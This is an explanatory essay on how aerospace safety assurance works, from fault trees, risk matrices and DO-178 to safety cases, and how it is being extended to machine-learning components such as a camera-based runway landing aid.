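# How aerospace safety assurance is being extended to trust, ethics and AI

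## What engineers mean by safety, risk, assurance and trust

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that other people can check, that a machine is acceptably unlikely to hurt anyone or destroy anything. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator accepts its makers' evidence. Engineers first developed the methods for mechanical parts that break, then extended them to software, crews and the organisations that run aircraft. They now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) whose behaviour comes from training data, and some want them to cover whether people trust a system and whether its use is ethical.

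The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a landing aid for pilots of small aircraft as a worked example in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The aid, Daedalean's Visual Landing System, has a forward-facing camera as its only outside sensor. A neural network trained on example images finds the runway in each picture, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft has strayed from the planned descent path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. The aid also gives an estimate of its own uncertainty and a flag for whether the guidance is valid. It is intended for daylight, clear weather and hard-surfaced runways, and it does not suggest actions to the pilot.

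To call this aid safe, someone would have to show that wrong guidance is rare enough and that pilots catch enough of it. To call it trusted, they would have to show that pilots rely on it, though this wouldn't show whether that reliance is justified. Whether the aid is ethical depends on other questions, such as who carries the risk and whether pilots who use it every day lose the skill of judging an approach by eye. People often use the three words interchangeably, as the aerospace researchers Hobbs and Li have observed, but a system can be safe, trusted or ethical without being the other two.

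### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Engineers who work on whole systems usually want a more specific definition. The US military standard quoted in *System Safety*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, describes a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. More fully, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when conditions are unfavourable. For the landing aid, one hazard is a display that guides the pilot towards a point beside the runway and marks the guidance as valid. This leads to harm only if the pilot believes the display and looks up too late.

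Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC make the likelihood depend on how often people meet the hazard, how often it turns into a dangerous event, and what chance they then have of avoiding or limiting the damage. Some invented numbers show why that last item matters. Suppose misleading guidance appears on one approach in 10,000, and pilots fail to notice it in one case out of 100. Unnoticed errors then occur on one approach in a million:

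1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that pilots get used to the aid, look out of the window less, and miss one error in ten. The rate rises tenfold, to one approach in 100,000, even though the aid itself has not changed.

Severity is the other half, and engineers often set the two against each other in a grid called a risk matrix. EASA's example assumes that the landing aid could contribute to failures up to the class "Hazardous", which in aviation is the second most severe, below "Catastrophic". (The word has a narrower sense there than in the definition of a hazard.)

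### Why "safe" leaves some risk

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety in nearly the same way, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. The traditional engineering definition counts only harm to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a dominant definition in the field, especially in industry.

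The word "unacceptable" is needed here because no aircraft could pass a stricter test. A glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes a stricter US definition of safety as freedom from the conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Read literally, it would rule out any aircraft carrying fuel. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards, and they advise writers of standards to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody takes the label for a guarantee. The risk that remains after designers have done what they can is called residual risk. Leaving the landing aid out of the cockpit would not reduce that risk to zero either, since pilots also misjudge landings without help.

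Deciding how much residual risk to accept is a value judgement. Measurement can, at best, produce a figure like "one unnoticed error in a million approaches", but it can't settle whether that is few enough. Somebody has to weigh the risk against the benefit (the aid might guide a pilot down when satellite navigation fails) and the cost of reducing it, and consider who bears it. The pilot chose to use the aid, but the passengers and the people who live under the approach path did not. Habli therefore wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer two questions: acceptable to whom, and given what else? ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and recommend reviewing it when better technology becomes affordable, so a design can stop being acceptable even if its risk has not increased.

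Once a regulator has set a risk threshold, an engineer can check a design against it by arithmetic, but choosing the threshold requires a judgement about what risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli point out that there is no universal level of acceptable risk, and that the criteria change with the industry and the application. Habli goes further and calls risk itself a social construct, because estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about data and users. Acceptability is a matter of judgement even without that stronger claim, since people who knew the probability exactly could still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

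### Assurance and certification

Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. A system can be safe without anyone having shown that it is. Assurance in aircraft development requires adequate confidence, which is less than proof. EASA defines it as planned and systematic actions to substantiate, at that level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

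Daedalean flew two flights and eighteen approaches in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network-based runway landing guidance*. The approaches included poor daylight, steep descents and sharp rolls, and the system identified a runway that was not in its training images from almost 5 km away. These results are good evidence that the idea works, but very weak evidence about rare errors. If an aid failed on one approach in ten, with each failure independent of the others, it would still have a 15% chance of completing eighteen approaches without a failure (0.9 to the power of 18). A claim of one failure in a million needs evidence that the training images cover the runways and weather the aid will meet, analysis of what happens when the network is wrong, and an argument for how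 these together support the claim.

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets its requirements. In the United States, makers of large transport aeroplanes must demonstrate compliance with the FAA's airworthiness standards (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The FAA and EASA recently approved an emergency system for the PC-12 Pro, a small turboprop, that can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land if the pilot can no longer fly (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Airbus has a camera-based landing aid that is closer to Daedalean's, but describes it as research, far from commercial certification (Airbus, 2026, *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits*). The requirements for such aids are also unsettled. EASA's first AI-specific rules were still a proposal in September 2026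 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

### Safety belongs to a system in use

Most safety engineers would say that the neural network in the landing aid can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. As the engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) summarises her reasoning that accidents seldom come from one broken component and more often from several incidents and unintended interactions among components.

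A component by itself can have reliability, which is the probability that it will do its job under specified conditions for a specified time. A component's reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Daedalean's aid lets the pilot select which runway to land on. If the pilot selects the wrong one, the network may find that runway's corners perfectly and guide the aircraft precisely to a runway where another aircraft is waiting, even though every component has worked. A camera that cuts out on every third flight is unreliable, but the landing is still safe if the validity flag switches off each time and the pilot lands by eye.

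The same network can also be acceptable in one system and not in another. EASA's example is an aid that only displays information, and EASA notes that connecting it to an autopilot would mean considering more severe failures. Acceptability also depends on the operating conditions. The description of the aid specifies altitude, descent angle, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Evidence gathered within those limits does not carry over to a landing outside them. ISO/IEC also expect designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted. This would seem to include a pilot who is running late and leaves the aid on as the light fades.

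People and procedures are also part of the system. The 2026 paper *Safety III* argues that hospital procedures to reduce infection are engineered just as pacemakers are, whether or not anyone calls the work engineering. Habli's notion of context includes workplace politics, for example when a service relies on AI because it is short of staff.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness of a person, such as a pilot, to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system, and in the way its makers built and tested it, that justify relying on it.

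In June 2024 the Australian National University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group held a workshop on this subject. Assaad's brief from the workshop, in *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, treats trust as a human concept because machines cannot trust. People who over-trust a system miss its errors because they assume its output is correct, while those who under-trust it ignore or misuse it and lose its potential benefits. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do in a given situation. EASA similarly distinguishes pilots' over-reliance from reliance, which still leaves room for oversight.

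Trust in a machine can also change when the machine has not. Assaad notes that one accident can destroy trust almost at once, even though every other unit of that type may be as reliable as it was the day before. Trust is therefore a poor measure of quality, but it still affects safety. If pilots come to trust an aid too much and miss one error in ten instead of one in a hundred, the risk rises tenfold, as calculated above. According to Assaad, the law requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems, but no comparable mandate yet exists for assuring trustworthiness.

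### Causes of harm and kinds of harm

Assaad's brief also contains a broader definition of safety, credited there to Leveson: "freedom from harm or unintended outcomes". Harm can be physical, psychological, social, cultural, economic or political, and includes loss of autonomy. The brief summarises opinions from a workshop, so it shows how some people in Australian defence think and is not a statement of policy. Read literally, the definition is very demanding, because it isn't limited to "unacceptable risk" and it covers outcomes that hurt nobody, such as a landing aid wrongly marking good guidance as invalid, so that the pilot has to attempt the landing again.

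Engineers can widen the scope of safety in two ways, which this definition makes easy to confuse. They can include new causes of injury or loss, or they can count new kinds of harm as injury or loss.

Software and training data are new causes of familiar harms: death, injury and wrecked aircraft. A program can do exactly what its programmers wrote, but if they wrote the wrong thing, the aircraft may touch down short of the runway. A network trained without images of snow-covered runways may put the runway's edges in the wrong place when there is snow.

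An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC guide defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The 2014 edition adds damage to the environment, so a fuel spill that injures nobody and damages no one's property now counts. Including unfair treatment would extend the definition further. For example, if software that scores trainee pilots marked one group down for no good reason, people could lose their careers even though no aircraft was in danger.

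When engineers extend safety to cover a new cause of harm, they need a way to find and analyse it, but they already know what they are trying to prevent and can still count crashes and injuries. For a new kind of harm, somebody must first decide what counts as an instance, how severe it is, and how much of it would be worth accepting to avoid an injury. Habli discusses causation and harm separately, and holds that discrimination or loss of privacy deserves systematic attention whether or not it is called safety. Fearnley and Habli use the term "concept creep" for the stretching of the word "safety".

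Whether the traditional definition of safety covers a fault can depend on the fault's consequences. Another of EASA's examples is a tool that listens to air traffic control and suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. Suppose the tool worked less well for controllers with certain accents. If it suggested a wrong frequency and the pilot missed a warning, leading to a collision, the traditional definition would already cover the bias as a cause. If nothing went wrong in the air but those controllers had to repeat themselves all day while their colleagues did not, only the wider definition would count the unfairness as a harm.

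## Calculating the failure of hardware, and why software did not fit, from the 1950s to the 1990s

Until the 1950s, aircraft engineers learned much of what they knew about safety from crashes. They flew a design, investigated whatever went wrong, fixed it and flew again, a routine later called "fly-fix-fly". This works only if a country can tolerate the accidents and has time to learn from each one, and neither condition held for long-range nuclear missiles.

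The US Air Force developed its first intercontinental ballistic missiles, Atlas and Titan, without giving anyone specific responsibility for safety. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts that each designer and engineer answered for the reliability of one component or subsystem, so many problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the Atlas silo explosions happened during fuelling, when the missile, the propellant plumbing and the crew's procedures had to work together. Because the missiles had no pilots, investigators could not blame pilot error. In system safety, the discipline that grew out of such losses, engineers look for hazards in the design and deal with them before anyone uses the system.

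### Fault trees

With Minuteman, the missile that replaced Atlas, the Air Force also had to worry about a launch that nobody had ordered. According to Ericson's (1999) history of fault tree analysis, H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed the method around 1961 to evaluate Minuteman's launch control system. Dave Haasl of Boeing saw that it had wider uses, and Boeing went on to apply it to the whole missile. The Air Force wanted the analysis to produce probabilities, including that of an inadvertent launch.

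To build a fault tree, engineers write the event they want to prevent at the top of the page, then identify what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until they reach events with known failure rates, such as a valve sticking.

Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, either of which can power the controls. It loses hydraulic power only if both fail, so the two failures meet at an AND gate. If each pump fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

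1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Two mediocre pumps make a very dependable pair. But now suppose that both draw on the same tank, and that on one flight in 100,000 contaminated fluid stops them both. This goes into the tree through an OR gate, where the probabilities of rare events very nearly add:

1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/1,000,000

The aircraft now loses hydraulic power on eleven flights in a million, and the fluid accounts for ten of them. Making the pumps ten times as reliable would cut failures of both pumps together to one flight in 100 million, but the total would still be about ten in a million. A third pump on the same tank would also barely help, whereas a second tank would remove most of the risk.

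Using fault trees well therefore depends mostly on finding shared causes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, describes three studies for this purpose. In the first, engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone to see which parts are next to each other. In the second, they trace everything that an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, could damage at once. In the third, they look for errors that separate parts might share, for example because the same mechanic serviced them.

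Boeing reported that designers who followed the critical paths in the Minuteman fault trees removed or controlled many hazards before any accident, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest missile in its inventory. Fault trees probably deserve only part of the credit, since Minuteman burned solid fuel and did not need the fuelling that had destroyed the Atlas silos. A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of, so an analyst who forgot the fluid tank could have done the arithmetic correctly and still reported one failure in a million.

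### MIL-STD-882 and the risk matrix

The US Department of Defense issued its first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969 and made system safety programmes mandatory, according to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012. The department amended it on 27 September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, and the document history on GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* lists that amendment as its newest entry.

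Engineers using the standard give each hazard a severity and a probability. "Catastrophic" means that the hazard could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" covers injuries too slight to cost anyone a day's work, and losses under $100,000. Probability runs from "Frequent" to "Improbable", with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

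| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. But the matrix is coarse, because "Remote" in the standard's numerical version covers probabilities from one in a thousand down to one in a million over the life of an item. Two deadly hazards can therefore both be rated "Serious" even when one is hundreds of times more likely than the other.

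The standard also ranks fixes in order of preference. The best is to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. If that isn't possible, engineers should alter the design to reduce the risk, then consider safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the two pumps, electric controls would eliminate the loss of hydraulic power, and separate tanks would make it less likely. A valve that shuts off contaminated fluid is a safety device, and a cockpit light is a warning. An instruction to check the fluid before every flight comes last because it depends on someone remembering to do it every time, even in a hurry.

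### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation needed a figure for how rare a catastrophic failure had to be. The FAA traces the one it uses to the British authorities' work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded EASA, set out the reasoning in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once in a million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the allowance for all system failures together is:

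1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

Nobody could check a design against that total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The authorities therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in the JAA's own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Each gets an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

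The famous figure thus combines a rough accident rate, a rough proportion and a convenient guess. That doesn't make it a bad target, but nobody measured it. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and less severe failures may happen more often:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
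| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The strictest rate is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, assuming around 100 million flight hours in total. The chance that a failure with this rate happens at least once is about one in ten. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, each right at its limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures.

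The FAA requires more than meeting the numerical target. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, except in rare cases where the failure is physically implausible or could only do harm in extremely rare conditions. The FAA also limits the chance that a backup has failed without anyone noticing. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed by the end of that interval is about one in 1,000, the most the FAA normally accepts. The main unit must then fail no more than once in a million hours for the pair to reach one in a billion.

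The calculation leaves out mistakes by crews and mechanics because the FAA considers it infeasible, for now, to assign probabilities to them. The analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. If that assumption is wrong, the probabilities based on it will be wrong too.

### Software faults and the Therac-25

The scheme assumes that parts fail at a measurable rate. Engineers can measure how often pumps wear out and wires break, but software does neither. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from the premise that a program's faults are present from its first day and stay until somebody removes them. Every copy has the same faults. A program may still appear to fail at random, because the situations that expose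 a fault occur at random.

Littlewood and Strigini add that software lacks the smoothness on which other engineers depend. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, and a designer can add a safety margin by making it thicker. A program that works for one set of inputs may fail when a single digit changes, and programmers have no equivalent way to add a margin. Building the same functions in hardware usually does not avoid the problem, because an equally complex circuit could contain the same hidden mistakes.

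The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of such faults killing people. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993. The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was never supposed to reach a patient without the target and other equipment in its path. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software instead.

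In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She was experienced and corrected the mistake within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software didn't register the change properly, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Such messages were common and usually harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. He received roughly a hundred times the intended dose and died some months later. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the fault by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough.

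A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the position of the equipment only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The counter rose by one on each pass and returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the equipment out of place.

In its 1983 fault tree analysis, the manufacturer had left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and had noted that software does not wear out. The tree included the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of one in 100 billion, but judging by the analysts' stated assumptions, this covered only faults in the computer's hardware. The software, which was the part of the machine most likely to kill someone, therefore added practically nothing to the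 calculated risk.

The older Therac-20 also had the editing fault, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, and users noticed only blown fuses. The program had been about as faulty for years. It became lethal only when the manufacturer removed the interlocks.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Engineers who cannot calculate a program's failure rate from its parts might try to measure it, by running the program for a long time and counting failures. The trouble is how long. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of one in a billion hours. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e raised to the power −T/1,000,000,000. To be 95% confident that a program is at least this good, testers need a run so long that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

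e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05

T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. If one did fail, fixing the fault would create a new program, and the count would in principle start again.

Butler and Finelli get a similar answer from a slightly stricter requirement, one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that only just met it would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, then sees it run for a billion hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will last another billion. The two analyses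 use different statistics, but both call for far more testing than is practical.

A possible shortcut is to track how a program improves as programmers remove its faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment, whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults left late in debugging rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

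Redundancy had worked for hardware such as pumps, so some engineers proposed it for software. Separate teams would write three versions of a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism would reject the output of any version that disagreed with the other two. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours.

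John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. This is partly because programmers find the same cases hard, so a case that one team gets wrong is more likely than average to be one that another team gets wrong. Like the shared fluid tank, this shared difficulty can make several versions fail at once, but engineers cannot find it on a drawing. Several versions may still be better than one, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that experiments show some gain, but engineers cannot multiply the versions' failure probabilities to reach one in a billion.

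A feasible test also cannot rule out rare coincident failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. The system could run for a century, most likely without a coincident failure, even though its failure rate is hundreds of times higher than the rate calculated by assuming that the versions fail independently.

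Faster computers have since helped a little. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that testers can now simulate far more hours of operation, but doubts about the simulator and the method of checking each answer limit what a longer test can show. They also say they never proposed a fixed limit for all software. A few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system may support a stronger claim than an air traffic control network can.

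### DO-178 and development assurance levels

Aviation regulators had already decided not to require a measured failure rate for software. The JAA guidance says that assessing the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing "is not feasible". It instead refers manufacturers to DO-178, a document from the US standards body RTCA that has an identical European counterpart. RTCA published the first edition in the early 1980s and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its statement that the available methods for predicting reliability from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

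Developers using DO-178 have to work more rigorously the more harm their software could do. An analysis of the whole aircraft first establishes the worst failure to which the software could contribute. That determines its level, often called a development assurance level, and the level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet:

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Required coverage of the code by tests |
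|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each outcome of a decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace code and tests back to requirements, and they must explain or remove any code that has no requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

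The last column shows how the rigour increases. For example, a line of code might allow the engines' thrust reversers to open if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, the tests must run that line. At level B, they must make the decision come out both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. With the lever pulled, changing only whether the aircraft is on the ground must change the outcome, and with the aircraft on the ground, changing only the lever must do the same. At any of these levels, a test based on the requirements would probably catch a condition the programmer had left out. The stricter coverage rules are meant to reveal gaps in the tests.

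None of this yields a failure rate. A level A rating does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers who enter that figure in a fault tree because of the rating have no basis for it. The US military took much the same position in MIL-STD-882E, under which engineers grade software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over it. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the software gets.

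### Whether a good process shows a good product

Even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software, according to a report from the US National Academies. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier summed up DO-178's position as requiring a very low probability of failure and then, since nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledge that some readers called this a caricature, but it isn't far from what the JAA guidance says.

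Their 1993 paper calculates how much confidence a good process can justify. If a company has used the same method on n projects, every one met its target, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next project will miss its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the projects as alike and assumes we know that each one really did succeed. In 2011 they complained that the industry still collected little hard evidence on which practices work. For example, they said, nobody counts the "proved" properties of programs that later turn out to be false.

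Defenders of DO-178 can point to its record in service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because developers failed to verify that the software met its requirements. They find this notable because the methods are fairly elementary, mostly code reviews, automated analysis and testing. These are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do them.

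This is strong evidence that the practices work for the kind of software that aviation has been building. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so decades of service provide more experience than any laboratory could. But those hours are spread over many programs, and they accumulate only once the software is carrying passengers. For a new program, the record supports an argument by resemblance, because the program was produced by the same sort of process as others that turned out well. The record also doesn't show how much of the success came from the 71 objectives and how much from experienced engineers, cautious design and backup systems. A newcomer might meet every objective and still lack all three.

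In a companion report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong makes up for the limits of testing. On this view, a process like DO-178's is useful because it forces developers to understand their program, which is harder when a component has learned its behaviour from data.

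Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft accidents to flawed requirements, meaning failures in deciding what the system should do and which hazards it had to withstand. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The software met its requirements. Leveson's 2004 accident model, STAMP, addresses accidents of this type, in which the system fails even though its parts work.

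MCAS also shows how much depends on the first step, the severity rating. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as no worse than "Major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise it and respond. If the rating had been "Catastrophic", the design would have had to meet the rule that no single failure, such as one faulty sensor, can bring the aircraft down. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and how long pilots take to respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does so.

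## The safety case, a written argument for safety, from the 1980s

Developers who meet all 71 of DO-178's objectives have shown that they followed the standard, but have not had to explain why following it makes an aircraft safe. As *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out, the committees that write such standards presumably work out this argument when they decide what evidence to require, but generally don't record it. Under a safety case regime, the company that builds or runs a system has to write the argument, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

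A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Under a conventional rule, the owner of a chemical plant might have to show that the wall of a tank is 12 millimetres thick. In a safety case, the owner would have to work out what could make the tank burst, describe the measures against it and argue that they are enough. The argument might still cite the wall's thickness, but only as one piece of evidence.

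### From reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. In Britain they became part of nuclear licensing, and *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* mentions a requirement for them under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a release of poisonous dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. According to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, those accidents and the European legislation they prompted made the approach common for major industrial hazards.

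A disaster that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, made the safety case much better known. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump from which the day shift had removed a safety valve for maintenance. The people in the control room had not received the paperwork about the valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers working near the water intakes.

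Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that complying with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. The first of his 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an offshore installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes the disaster as a huge boost to safety cases in hazardous industries, though not their origin.

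An operator had to demonstrate that it managed safety adequately and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In British law this means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Wilkinson stresses that Cullen's inquiry recommended both safety cases and detailed rules. But North Sea installations differed so much in design, equipment and ownership that no rulebook could have covered them all.

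Railways and the armed forces also adopted safety cases. According to AmSECT, an American society for specialists in heart-lung machines, Britain extended the requirement to high-rise housing in October 2023, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. But Zotov wrote in 2021 that few civil aviation authorities required safety cases, although some operators used them voluntarily.

### Claims, evidence and Goal Structuring Notation

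Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, complains that many safety cases contain hundreds of pages of fault trees and similar analyses with little explanation of what the analyses prove, so the reader has to guess at the argument. Kelly concludes that a company can have a document called "the Safety Case" without having an actual argument for safety.

In the 1990s Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which engineers draw the argument as a diagram. They write the main claim at the top and break it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Researchers at Adelard, a London consultancy, developed a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had studied how people justify claims in ordinary argument, where strict logical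 proof is rare. By 2003 engineers had used GSN for the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce engine controls and an extension of the London Underground.

The camera-based landing aid can serve as an example. The argument and all the numbers here are invented, and a real case would be far longer:

| Part | Shape in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Rectangle | The landing aid is acceptably safe |
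| Context | Rounded rectangle | "Acceptably safe" means at most one unnoticed error in a million approaches, in daylight and clear weather |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Multiply the aid's error rate by the share of errors that pilots miss |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Pilots notice errors equally well in all the conditions where the aid makes them |
| Claim about the aid | Rectangle | It gives misleading guidance on at most one approach in 10,000 |
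| Evidence | Circle | 30,000 test approaches without an error |
| Claim about pilots | Rectangle | They miss at most one error in 100 |
| Evidence | Circle | A simulator trial in which pilots caught all 300 errors |
| Claim about use | Rectangle | Pilots use the aid only in daylight and clear weather |
| Evidence | Circle | Records from a year of trial flights |

The test sizes come from the same calculation as the three billion hours of software testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens no more than once in a given number of trials, testers need about three times that number of trials without a failure. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 approaches, and a limit of one in 100 takes 300 simulated errors. If all the claims hold, the aid just meets its target of one unnoticed error in a million approaches.

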